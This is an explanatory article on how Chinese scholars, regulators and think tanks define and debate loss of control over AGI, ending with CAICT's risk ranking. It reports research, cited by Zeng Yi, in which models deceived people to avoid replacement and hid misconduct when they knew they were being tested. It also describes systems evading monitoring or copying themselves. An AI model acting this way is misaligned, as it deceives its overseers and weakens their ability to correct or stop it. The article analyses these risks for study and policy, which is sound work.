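# Loss of control over artificial general intelligence in Chinese academic and policy debate

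## What does "loss of control" mean in Chinese policy language, and who uses it?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In China the idea has spread from scientists' papers to regulators' documents, including a national safety framework first published in 2024. Xi Jinping, the country's top leader, raised it in a speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. The Chinese word is 失控 (shīkòng), literally "to lose control". Speakers use it for anything from misbehaving software to a threat to human survival, so counting how often it appears in official texts would show little. To judge what a particular use means, readers need to know the related terms and who in the Chinese system can impose binding rules on whom.

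### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets a slightly higher standard, "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and calls such a system hypothetical. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and Chinese texts often use it loosely for existing models with broad capabilities. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk on behalf of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models. Most of those policies promote development, and they do not necessarily mean that provincial officials expect a machine to rival people.

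Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It can fail in mundane ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misuse, by contrast, is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, with the system doing as they ask. Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, so progress accelerates.

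An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with little human direction. *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (Tang, 2026) gives the official Chinese definition from the May 2026 guidelines, which begins with autonomous perception and memory. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. This limits the developer's control because it cannot recall copies that others already hold.

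Bengio and colleagues give a narrow definition of loss of control that is useful for comparison: one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems must be able to undermine control, for example by evading monitoring or copying themselves to new machines, and must tend to use that ability. People must also deploy them where they have enough access to do harm. This definition excludes a chatbot that states falsehoods or an agent that botches a task before its user switches it off. Misuse is mostly separate, but the two can overlap because a person could instruct a system to escape control. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive form, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them.

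China had a representative on the advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers, so this definition is not purely Western. The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government, so the definition is not the Chinese government's either.

### Three Chinese words

Official texts tend to use 失控 briefly and without defining it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 speech, thinks Xi's use of the word is probably best understood as AI systems going wrong in operation. She finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way international safety researchers do. She also points to an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before the speech, that leans towards a wider idea of human control,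 which includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. This concern is closer to the passive form of loss of control than to a machine that resists shutdown.

安全 (ānquán) is even harder to translate because English divides its meaning between "safety" and "security". Bengio and colleagues use "safety" for a low likelihood of harm and "security" for resistance to interference such as cyberattacks. 安全 covers both, as well as the security of the state, so translators have to choose. The translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses "safety" in most places, although the Chinese drafters chose "security" for their own English title.

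A February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, shows how much 安全 covers. CSET found more than 30 specific risks in it. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, would be familiar anywhere. Others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, and one clause calls for a security assessment of the supply chain for the underlying hardware. Ng points out that the document also advises developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception and self-replication.

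可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", is the word nearest to 失控. It appears in the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控), which Chinese leaders have applied to AI since at least 2018. The slogan is also in the official account of a study session held on 25 April 2025 by the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* reproduces that account in Chinese and English. The meaning of 可控 depends heavily on context, and the word occurs twice in the account with two different meanings.

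The earlier passage is about high-end chips and basic software. Xi wants an AI hardware and software system that is 自主可控, "autonomous and controllable". An editor's note on the session in DigiChina's *Forum* explains that 自主 clearly means independence from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Control here means China's control over its own supply, and the danger is that a foreign government could cut that supply off. According to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), industry ministry officials had made the same argument about telecommunications years before, saying that foreign networks tend not to be "controllable" and that China must therefore build its own.

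Further down, Xi calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI is 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable). Here, the thing to be controlled is AI itself. Monitoring and emergency response suggest people keeping control of a machine, but Xi does not say so explicitly. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in the same forum that Xi named no specific technology or risk scenario.

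The slogan can also concern what people read. *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) defines content security partly as the conformity of information with political, legal and moral requirements, and was published under a heading that pairs AI 安全 with 自主可控. A regulator who calls a chatbot safe and controllable may mean mainly that it follows the Party line. Alex Colville of the China Media Project describes a March 2025 standard under which developers test their models for 31 main risks, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that is updated monthly. Violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official code of public values, are first on the list of risks.

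The neighbouring words are usually the best guide to what 可控 means. It is about supply when it appears beside chips and basic software, and about content when it appears beside "orientation" or "values". It is more likely to be about the machine itself when it appears beside monitoring or emergency response. Some sentences mix these contexts. In China Electronics News (2022), the commentator Zheng Hao asks for algorithms with correct orientation and plenty of "positive energy" whose development is safe, controllable and a product of indigenous innovation. It is unclear which kind of control he means, and he may well mean all of them.

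Analysts disagree about how much of this other countries share. Seventeen Chinese firms signed a pledge on AI 安全 in December 2024, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, read it as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville objects that 10 of the 17 also had input into the standard with the 31 risks, so they probably understood 安全 in the Party's sense. His evidence is a good reason not to treat 安全 in a Chinese document as proof of concern about runaway AI, but it does not show that such concern is absent. The TC260 document of February 2024, for example, covers both political content and self-replication.

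### Who speaks

The Party leadership sets direction through speeches, plenary meetings of the Central Committee and Politburo study sessions. An expert lectures at each study session, but the sessions also serve to send signals to lower officials and forge consensus among them, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, cited in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the account of the first session on AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leadership's direction into programmes such as "AI Plus", which is meant to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation, as PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes.

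The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator, but it had only a marginal role after the 2017 national AI plan, when the science ministry coordinated the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts CAC among the agencies for content control and information management. CAC later took charge of algorithms and chatbots, and its background partly explains why Chinese AI rules focus so much on content. TC260, which works under CAC's auspices, sets standards for "almost everything related to cyber and data security" (The Diplomat, 2025).

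The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry's growth. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests AI products. The responsibilities of these bodies constantly overlap. For example, CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026).

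The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, approaches AI in terms of threats to the state; *AI Safety in China #20*, a Concordia AI newsletter, covers remarks on AI by its minister. The foreign ministry presents China's proposals to other governments, so its texts mainly show what China wants others to hear, and only secondarily what its domestic rules are. A newer group, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States.

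The other speakers are state laboratories, universities and firms, which are the most likely to discuss loss of control at length. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the scientists Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, argues that their views matter because not all policy comes from Xi and the "world of ideas" helps to frame it. Scholarship and government also overlap. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University study of risk in the "age of superintelligence", lists a member of the China Electronics Standardization Institute among its advisers. Still, a professor's warning about human extinction is only a personal view unless a government agency adopts it.

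### Which documents carry weight

The table runs from the strongest legal force to the weakest.

| Kind of document | Force | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, from the national legislature | Binds everyone | Settled duties and penalties | New worries, which reach statutes late |
| Departmental rule, from CAC and other agencies | Binds the firms in its scope | What regulators can demand now | How strictly they enforce it |
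| Mandatory national standard (code GB) | Binding | Exact technical demands | Concern about risks outside its scope |
| Agency opinions and guidelines | Instruct lower offices and steer firms | Priorities, and which agencies share a task | Penalties |
| Voluntary national standard (code GB/T) | Not binding in itself | Methods that regulators and firms accept | Compliance |
| Framework, from TC260 | None | What official experts count as a risk | Whether anyone must act on it |
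| Leader's speech or meeting account | No legal force, high political authority | The direction officials should take | The specific risk or measure in mind |
| Expert draft law | None | What jurists think workable | What the state will adopt |

A departmental rule is easy to recognise. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the provisions on recommendation algorithms, is a numbered order that carries the names of four agency heads, cites the laws it is based on, and gives the date it takes effect, 1 March 2022. Its first article lists its aims as upholding core socialist values, national security, the public interest, citizens' rights and the healthy growth of internet services. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, the main binding rule for chatbots, have a similar emphasis. The Jamestown Foundation notes that they require providers to prevent content that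 incites subversion or damages the national image.

Voluntary standards in China work much like conditions for launching a model. A company must file a model with CAC before legally launching it, and Colville reports that the model must meet the agency's standards to be approved. However, CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the final national standard, cautions that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release new versions so quickly.

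TC260's technical document of February 2024 specified long-term risks, but the first draft of the national standard based on it, from May, no longer did. Ng reports that the committee then wrote extensively about frontier risks, including AI that becomes uncontrollable, in the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check whether any Chinese statement about loss of control was later included in a more binding document. According to Ng, regulators could make such concerns binding without a new law by adding new dangers to the safety assessment that developers already have to make of their own models when they register them.

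Speeches and Party resolutions sit near the bottom of the table, which understates their importance. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, classed AI safety with public safety and national security, alongside biological security and natural disasters. Ng ranks plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. These documents do not require firms to run tests, but every ministry has to show that it is doing something in response. The ministries decide how soon to act and which risks to address.

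Expert drafts are the easiest documents to read too much into, because they look like law. After the government announced plans for AI legislation in 2023, two teams of scholars wrote model laws, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both drafts included special requirements for systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. A senior official of the legislature then signalled a preference for applying existing rules flexibly and running local trials.

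## Why do some Chinese scholars think AGI could escape human control?

Official documents mention the danger but rarely argue for it. Scholars make the arguments in journal articles, lectures and interviews, and they do not all mean the same kind of machine or the same kind of failure. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature. In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean that something stops working as its rules or users require, or that people lose the ability to steer it. Scholars sometimes cite evidence of machines breaking down to support the conclusion that nobody could steer them, and that inference needs checking each time.

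### The engineers' case of 2021

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the more detailed early accounts of why AGI could escape human control. The paper's seven authors include Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, and its listed affiliation is Peking University's computer science department. The journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published it in the third issue of 2021, under a heading that pairs AI 安全 (safety or security) with 自主可控 (independent and controllable), although the paper is not about dependence on foreign suppliers.

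Liu and colleagues define AGI not only by what a system can do, as most definitions do, but also by consciousness, values and a worldview. They also allow for biological instincts and a kind of "machine with a soul". They expect AGI to obey people at first and then gradually start making its own decisions. They attribute the risk of losing control to models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.

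The technical point about interpretation is hard to dispute for today's neural networks. If engineers cannot explain a system, they cannot confirm that nothing else has influenced its objective while it runs. The paper gives the example of a machine that diagnoses patients. Doctors could estimate its reliability statistically, but they could not fully trust it without knowing which factors it considered. This is a good reason to distrust the machine, but not to expect it to resist correction. As countermeasures, the paper recommends research into a mathematical theory of deep learning, analysis of what each component of a model contributes, and designs based on the human brain. It also recommends meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, in the hope that this will help to develop a consciousness similar to that of humans. That hope is odd in a paper that lists machine consciousness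 as a danger, and odder still given its conclusion that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative.

Unreliability is the best documented source of risk and the one that has least to do with AGI. The paper cites a European rocket that failed because a number was too long for its hardware, and the Wall Street "flash crash", in which a wrong assumption in a trading system led to serious errors in stock prices. It predicts that hackers will attack AGI as they attack other software, and recommends standardising model design, training methods, datasets and security guarantees, and being careful with third-party components. The paper also mentions aircraft whose crews could not switch from a faulty autopilot to manual control. Those crews did lose control of a machine, but the autopilot had no aims of its own, and better engineering would have been enough to prevent the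 accident.

Only the argument about consciousness leads to a machine beyond human control, and it conflates two claims. The first is that AGI could write the rules of its own development better than people can, improve itself repeatedly and far exceed human understanding. The second is that it could become conscious and stop taking orders. Scholars who make this argument admit that nobody knows whether AI has anything like human consciousness or how it would come about. Self-improvement is also a conjecture, but engineers can look for signs of it. Nor does the argument need consciousness, since a system that pursues the wrong goal and is more capable than the people trying to stop it could be dangerous without being conscious.

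Liu and colleagues compare the relationship between people and AGI to what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully see what it is doing. The difference, they argue, is that AGI can adapt its strategy to what it knows, so good behaviour in early tests does not show how reliable the system will be later.

The paper's claim that behaviour is an unreliable guide creates a problem for its own countermeasures, which all work on behaviour. It proposes explicit rules that limit what a system may do, "trusted computing" that checks each action against expectations, and an outside mechanism that interrupts bad actions. Constant monitoring partly addresses the problem, because it can stop an act that no test predicted. But the monitor still has to recognise the act as bad, which may not be easy with a much more capable system.

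For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in many fields, they propose choosing the machine's motives in advance. They consider four methods: writing the goals or rules down, limiting the machine's ambition, enhancing an agent whose motives are already acceptable, and giving it a procedure for working out its own standards. They acknowledge that an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles, and that acceptable motives might not survive a large increase in intelligence. They also see a problem with loading human values directly, since no table could cover every situation. They conclude that only whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire human brain, could reproduce how people come by their values, though this remedy is at least as speculative as the danger.

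Liu and colleagues argue that work on AGI security has to start early, even if true AI is very far off, as some researchers they quote thought. They say an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would be catastrophic by default, though they assert this more than they show it. They also complain that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI.

### Does a machine need to be conscious?

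Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019) that the danger of AI will come from self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". A machine that can reflect on its own system would know how to remake that system with new rules, and could therefore escape the rules people use to control it. If it could also invent a language as powerful as human natural language, it could do whatever it wanted, and it would be most dangerous if it learned human desires.

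Much of Zhao's argument would hold even if the machine were not conscious. He considers it dangerous because it can inspect and rewrite the rules it runs on, and software might do that without any conscious experience. Zhao would presumably reject this reading, since he contrasts self-consciousness with capacity. Three years later, in his 2022 book, he still defined super-AI by self-consciousness and treated it as a metaphysical and political problem, according to Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

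Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an earlier essay in which Zhao calls superintelligence an existential risk and sets conditions for making it safe. People would need practically boundless energy, so that they and the machines do not compete for resources. Engineers would build something like a bomb into an AI to destroy it if it tries to modify its own programming. The world would also need a new politics, which Zhao calls Tianxia, "all under heaven".

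A system clever enough to rewrite its rules may also be clever enough to find the trigger for Zhao's bomb. And because a system that learns is always altering itself, somebody has to define which alterations count. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) surveys responses to superintelligence and notes that the proposer of a "Gödel bomb" later abandoned the idea. The Gödel bomb sounds very much like Zhao's device, but it may not be the same one.

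Other Chinese philosophers challenge the premise. Qin Zizhong, in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of artificial intelligence and its limits"), objects that Zhao defines only human self-consciousness. Zhao doesn't explain how a machine would acquire it or offer a test that would show it had. Without a test, nobody could tell whether the danger had arrived or when to act. Qin proposes a test based on how a system ranks its values, including how much it values itself relative to its goals. This is more concrete than Zhao's account, but a machine that feels nothing can also rank values, so the test may detect an agent with stable priorities rather than a conscious one. For the purpose of control, detecting stable priorities may be more useful than detecting consciousness.

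Jiang Yi of Shanxi University argues in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness* (2019) that Chinese philosophers were wrong to debate whether AI has self-consciousness before distinguishing self-consciousness from intelligence. If he is right, progress in intelligence, however great, does not by itself show that a conscious machine is on the way. This seriously weakens Zhao's argument but has much less effect on the engineers' point about testing, which is about intelligence alone.

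In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma accept that machines could in principle be conscious, on the view that a mind depends on how it functions and not on what it is made of, but they doubt that systems like ChatGPT could lead to general intelligence. They still argue, using evolutionary theory and game theory, that people and several kinds of intelligent being could live together in harmony. Game theory supports this only under some conditions. Cooperation tends to last when each side can harm or benefit the other, and those who worry about superintelligence expect people to become unable to do either.

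### Is AI only a tool?

A more sweeping objection is that none of this can happen because AI is a tool. Dai and Zhao (2023), in *An Alternative Philosophical Interpretation Concerning AI* (this Zhao is Zhao Hongmei of Hubei University), hold that AI's overall intelligence logically cannot exceed that of human beings overall. Even if they are right, control could still fail, because a machine could get past the people supervising it without outdoing humanity as a whole. Dai and Zhao also reject the machine uprising but keep a version of the slow, passive loss of control. They think that technology meant to make up for human shortcomings also takes abilities away from people and can turn people's development against them.

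Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, argues in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), an article in *Social Sciences in China*, that AI's development has breaks in it, where many people see steady progress from programmable computers through machine learning and instruction-following models to superintelligence. He compares this path to a rock that has cracked without quite splitting. In his account, AI changes from a tool into an agent, then from an instrument for getting knowledge into a subject that has knowledge, and finally into a new kind of active being, an "other" that people must face. If he is right, experience with controllable tools is of little help in controlling what comes later, which is why he thinks humans could lose control.

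However, a conceptual break does not necessarily involve a change in engineering. A model that acts as an agent may differ from an earlier chatbot mainly in having tools, memory and more training, and whoever provides the tools can take them away. Yang could answer that the practical relationship still changes once people delegate decisions. But the risk would then depend on how much access people give the system, which a regulator can measure and limit, rather than on whether the system has become an "other".

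Yang's survey of remedies is more practical. He considers the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "scientist AI", which he notes many find too idealistic. He also considers superalignment, the project of aligning systems more intelligent than people, and says it has a solid logical foundation. Finally, he discusses a Kantian principle that would have a system shut down for the sake of treating humans as ends. This principle restates the problem, since a system that reliably shut down when it should would already be under control.

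### AI that improves AI

The argument from recursive self-improvement does not depend on a theory of mind, and its advocate, Zheng Nanning, is more prominent than those of the other arguments. Zheng is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. *全球专家论道AI* ("Experts from around the world discuss AI"; Song 2025) reports that at WAIC that July he divided AI's development into four stages. In the first, people typed in knowledge and rules. In the second, they picked out features of the data for machines to learn from. In the third and present stage, deep learning, machines learn from raw data and labels. In the fourth, "intent-driven" stage, which Zheng equates with AGI, people will supply only tasks and goals, and the machine will perceive and understand the world as a person does.

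Zheng's warning took up one slide, and Song's article does not mention it. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Zheng argued that AI is already showing a capacity to improve itself, that it will develop faster once it controls its own training, and that it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that companies or countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight and their ability to explain what their systems do. Concordia AI calls this a warning about loss of control in its key points, but later writes that Zheng "appeared" to voice such a concern. One slide is thin evidence for a worked-out position, but Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

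Zheng was repeating an idea that Chinese scientists had discussed for a decade. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts a 2015 article in which Huang Tiejun saw no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain". He counted recursive self-improvement among its advantages over the human brain, and thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. In 2021, he and his co-authors used roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape, with a rising sea covering those that computers have mastered. They argued that control becomes a problem when computers master AI design, because people would no longer decide how the algorithms work and nobody could permanently guarantee that they are reliable.

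The argument is weakest where it moves from faster progress to loss of control. People own the data centres, pay for the electricity and decide whether a new version runs, and improvement may slow down as the easy gains run out. The best answer is Zheng's second point, that a developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to let the system run its own training and to shorten the checks. People may therefore give up control well before any machine takes it. On that reading, loss of control does not require an intelligence explosion, only AI that changes faster than its supervisors can keep up with. Neither account gives a remedy from Zheng, though the natural one would be to keep people in charge of training and to slow deployment.

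Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, presents the same capacity as progress. His *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI", 2024) names "autonomous intelligence" among five directions for large models, meaning agents that plan tasks, write code and reach a high degree of self-iteration and self-upgrading. His disagreement with Zheng may be smaller than it looks, because an agent that improves how it does its own tasks is far from one that trains its successor, although there is no obvious point between the two at which everyone would know to stop.

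### Zeng Yi and the behaviour of existing models

By 2026, scholars could point to something AI models had already done. Zeng Yi works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. He made his case that January in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the whole world watching superintelligence?"), an interview in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper.

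Zeng separates AGI, which he regards as a tool at or near the human level, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect and come close to being alive. He expects it to have its own consciousness and thoughts that people could hardly understand, let alone control. So far this is close to the engineers' paper. Then he turns to research on today's large language models. Some models that faced replacement used deception to protect themselves. Others, on realising that they were being tested, deliberately hid their misconduct. If AGI already behaves like this, he asks, what should people expect of superintelligence? (He is using AGI in the loose Chinese sense here, for models that already exist.)

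Zeng argues that if a superintelligence's goals differ even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He also argues that the machine will inevitably learn human misconduct, because the data on the internet is full of it. He thinks the current alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, will probably fail. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Zeng does not explain why it would fail, but a likely reason is that people cannot rate answers they don't understand.

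Zeng names no study, so his readers cannot check the evidence. The evidence is also weak because researchers usually write the scenarios in which models deceive. A model that lies to avoid replacement may be continuing a familiar kind of story from its training text, without any wish to survive. Zeng's remark about internet data largely answers this objection, since if a model has learned deceit from people, it can deceive whether or not it wants anything. But the behaviour cannot support his claim that superintelligence will be conscious, which is as speculative as it was in 2021.

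For ordinary problems such as leaks of private data, Zeng proposes a continuing cycle of attack, defence and evaluation. His long-term aim, still unmet, is safety that works like a gene nobody can delete. Song reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has similarly called for "endogenous" safety that works like an immune system, instead of the outer firewall others rely on. Open-weight models make both goals harder to reach because users can retrain them. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt noted at the same conference that most of China's leading models are open.

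Zeng thinks rules imposed from outside will not be enough, so superintelligence should develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own. Liu and colleagues instead want a machine that serves passively and is safe because it has no initiative. Zeng's machine would have initiative, and its safety would depend on that initiative being good. A serious objection is that a machine with its own conscience may refuse an instruction for a bad reason as well as a good one, and that a morality it worked out for itself might not put people first. Zeng could reply that the alternative is to control something more intelligent than ourselves with rules we wrote, which he expects to fail. That reply supports moral AI as a last resort, but it does not show that anyone knows how to build it. Zeng himself advises developers to go a little slower until the foundations are safe.

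The English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) keep the more speculative half of the argument, including its description of superintelligence as life-like and conscious and its call to slow down. They omit the discussion of models that deceived people and hid their misconduct, and the point about human misdeeds in the data.

The argument has partly moved from conscious machines to observed behaviour. In 2019 Zhao treated consciousness as more important than capacity, and in 2021 Liu and colleagues listed it as a source of risk. In July 2025 Zheng talked about systems that improve themselves. The same week, Chinese and foreign scientists said in a joint statement that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI notes that their earlier statements had mostly placed such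 risks in the future. In *Multidimensional Transformation*, Jiang and Li describe a similar turn in the philosophy of AI, from metaphysical speculation to questions of engineering.

Scholars have added observed behaviour to their case, but few have given up the older argument about machine consciousness. Wei Yidong (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How to choose the course of AI development"), notes that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 revived the dispute over whether machines can be conscious. Lin Zuoquan (2025), in *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), cites surveys in which the public tends to think chatbots are conscious while experts tend to think they are not. Zeng uses the new evidence to support a fear that still centres on a conscious machine.

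### Institutions that fail before the machine does

Some scholars base their arguments on people and institutions, including two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science who published in August 2020. One of them, Liu Yidong (2020), argues in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major risks of science and technology and the crisis of human safety") that every line of defence against "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识) has serious holes, while trade wars, technology wars and arms races push research ahead. He wants new ways of making decisions and a shift from competition to cooperation.

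His colleague Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), extends the worry to "strong" AI, roughly what others call AGI. He argues that ethical principles do not bind anyone, companies fail to govern themselves, terrorists can use the technology, and no area of research is off limits. He concludes that present governance will largely fail to contain the risk, and he proposes a new academic field to study it. His premises are about human conduct, and a reader can check them against the record. Bad governance explains why nobody would stop a dangerous machine, but the argument relies on the engineers to show that the machine would be dangerous, and this is its weak point.

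Weng Chunlu (2025) gives a more recent, legal version of this concern in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), warning of an AI "Chernobyl". Weng was then a doctoral student in politics and law at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He argues that existing controls cover the process and the result, but do not address whoever or whatever carries the risk in the first place, or how an accident affects later generations. As a result, after a disaster it may be impossible to say who was responsible, and the harm may keep spreading.

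Weng proposes designing for the worst case. He asks for transparency in algorithms, data flows and human-machine interaction, so that responsibility can be traced. He also calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and back-up systems to keep a failure from becoming a disaster. Further rules would stop harm from passing to the next generation, including harm from energy consumption and the breakdown of social ties. His proposal covers much more than loss of control, which makes it somewhat less persuasive.

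Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), argue that people who liken AI to nuclear technology overlook differences between the two, from their properties to their effects on the world. They also object to the Cold War picture that comes with the analogy, because it reduces the world to two powers. They mainly criticize the use of nuclear controls as a model for governing AI internationally, so Weng could reply that he borrows only the Chernobyl accident. His thresholds and back-ups are also ordinary safety engineering and make sense without that example. But the differences matter for his thresholds, because a reactor stands in one place and has gauges for heat and pressure, while a model can exist in many copies and has no comparable gauge to show how close it is to escaping control.

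The essay *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("China's AI legislation"), in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, applies this criticism to lawmaking. It argues that if legislators work from a list of fears, "risk anxiety" will take over and they will treat very different systems at different stages of development alike. It instead traces many of the risks to a mismatch between the two characters of 智能 ("intelligence"), 智 (wisdom) and 能 (capability), and says law should match capability, wisdom and task to one another. This is a good argument against strict rules for every chatbot, but it does little to answer worries about AGI, since a system with enormous capability and too little wisdom is more or less what Zeng fears.

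### How much of this comes from the West?

Much of the argument comes from abroad, and the engineers borrowed the most. Liu and colleagues took their four ways of choosing a machine's motives from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. The "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI that obeyed people while it was weak stops obeying, also comes from Bostrom, as does the example of an AI that makes people smile in the wrong way. The American institute behind Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, also hosts a Chinese translation of his 2006 paper on AI as a global risk, though this does not show that any of the scholars here read it. Yang weighs proposals from abroad. Chen, a political scientist at Fudan, frames the debate in *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the age of AI") with the Western terms "effective accelerationism", the view that technology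 should advance as fast as possible, and "superalignment". He then rejects both technological utopia and doom in favour of a new humanism. Zeng's evidence comes from experiments he does not attribute. His hope for a moral machine resembles the speech that the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave at WAIC, where he compared the task to bringing up a child to be good, but this does not prove that Zeng borrowed the idea.

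Other parts are Chinese. Tianxia is Zhao's own adaptation of a classical idea, and Liu Yidong writes about ruin-causing knowledge in general, with AI as one case. Liu Yidong, Weng and Zeng all use "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a standard Party phrase for preparing for the worst outcome. It lets an author raise an extreme risk without claiming that it is likely, which may help explain why the phrase appears in the work of philosophers and lawyers as well as in Party newspapers.

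Some criticism focuses on the foreign origins of these arguments. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, written for the same Tsinghua centre that produced the glossary, treats "existential risk" as an American framing that draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems. She has a point, since debate about hypothetical superintelligence does tend to make the few companies trying to build it look all-important. But an argument's origin does not settle whether it is sound, and Liu Yidong's complaint that competition is wearing down every safeguard would apply equally to laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou.

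## How likely and how urgent do Chinese experts think that is?

Chinese experts seldom put a percentage on the chance that humans will lose control of AGI. The nearest thing to an official estimate is probably in an AI safety report published on 24 November 2025 by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CAICT accepts that this could happen and that the harm would be very severe, but it gives the risk only "medium-low" priority because it thinks loss of control is unlikely to happen soon.

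### How CAICT ranks the risks

According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT sorts risks into four levels based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved.

| Priority | What puts a risk there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe harm and high likelihood, already visible in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low severity, but high likelihood and mature technology | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries |
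| Medium-low | Very high severity, but low near-term likelihood and immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | No threat yet to the physical world, or limited reach even online | Uses of AI in new fields that are still at the proof-of-concept stage |

CAICT ranks a leak of customer data, which does limited harm, above an event it considers very severe, so likelihood and maturity together outweigh severity. If CAICT multiplied severity by probability, an improbable catastrophe could still rank first, depending on how improbable it was. Including maturity also counts roughly the same fact against AGI twice, because a technology that does not exist yet is bound to be immature, and that immaturity is also the main reason to think the risk is not close.

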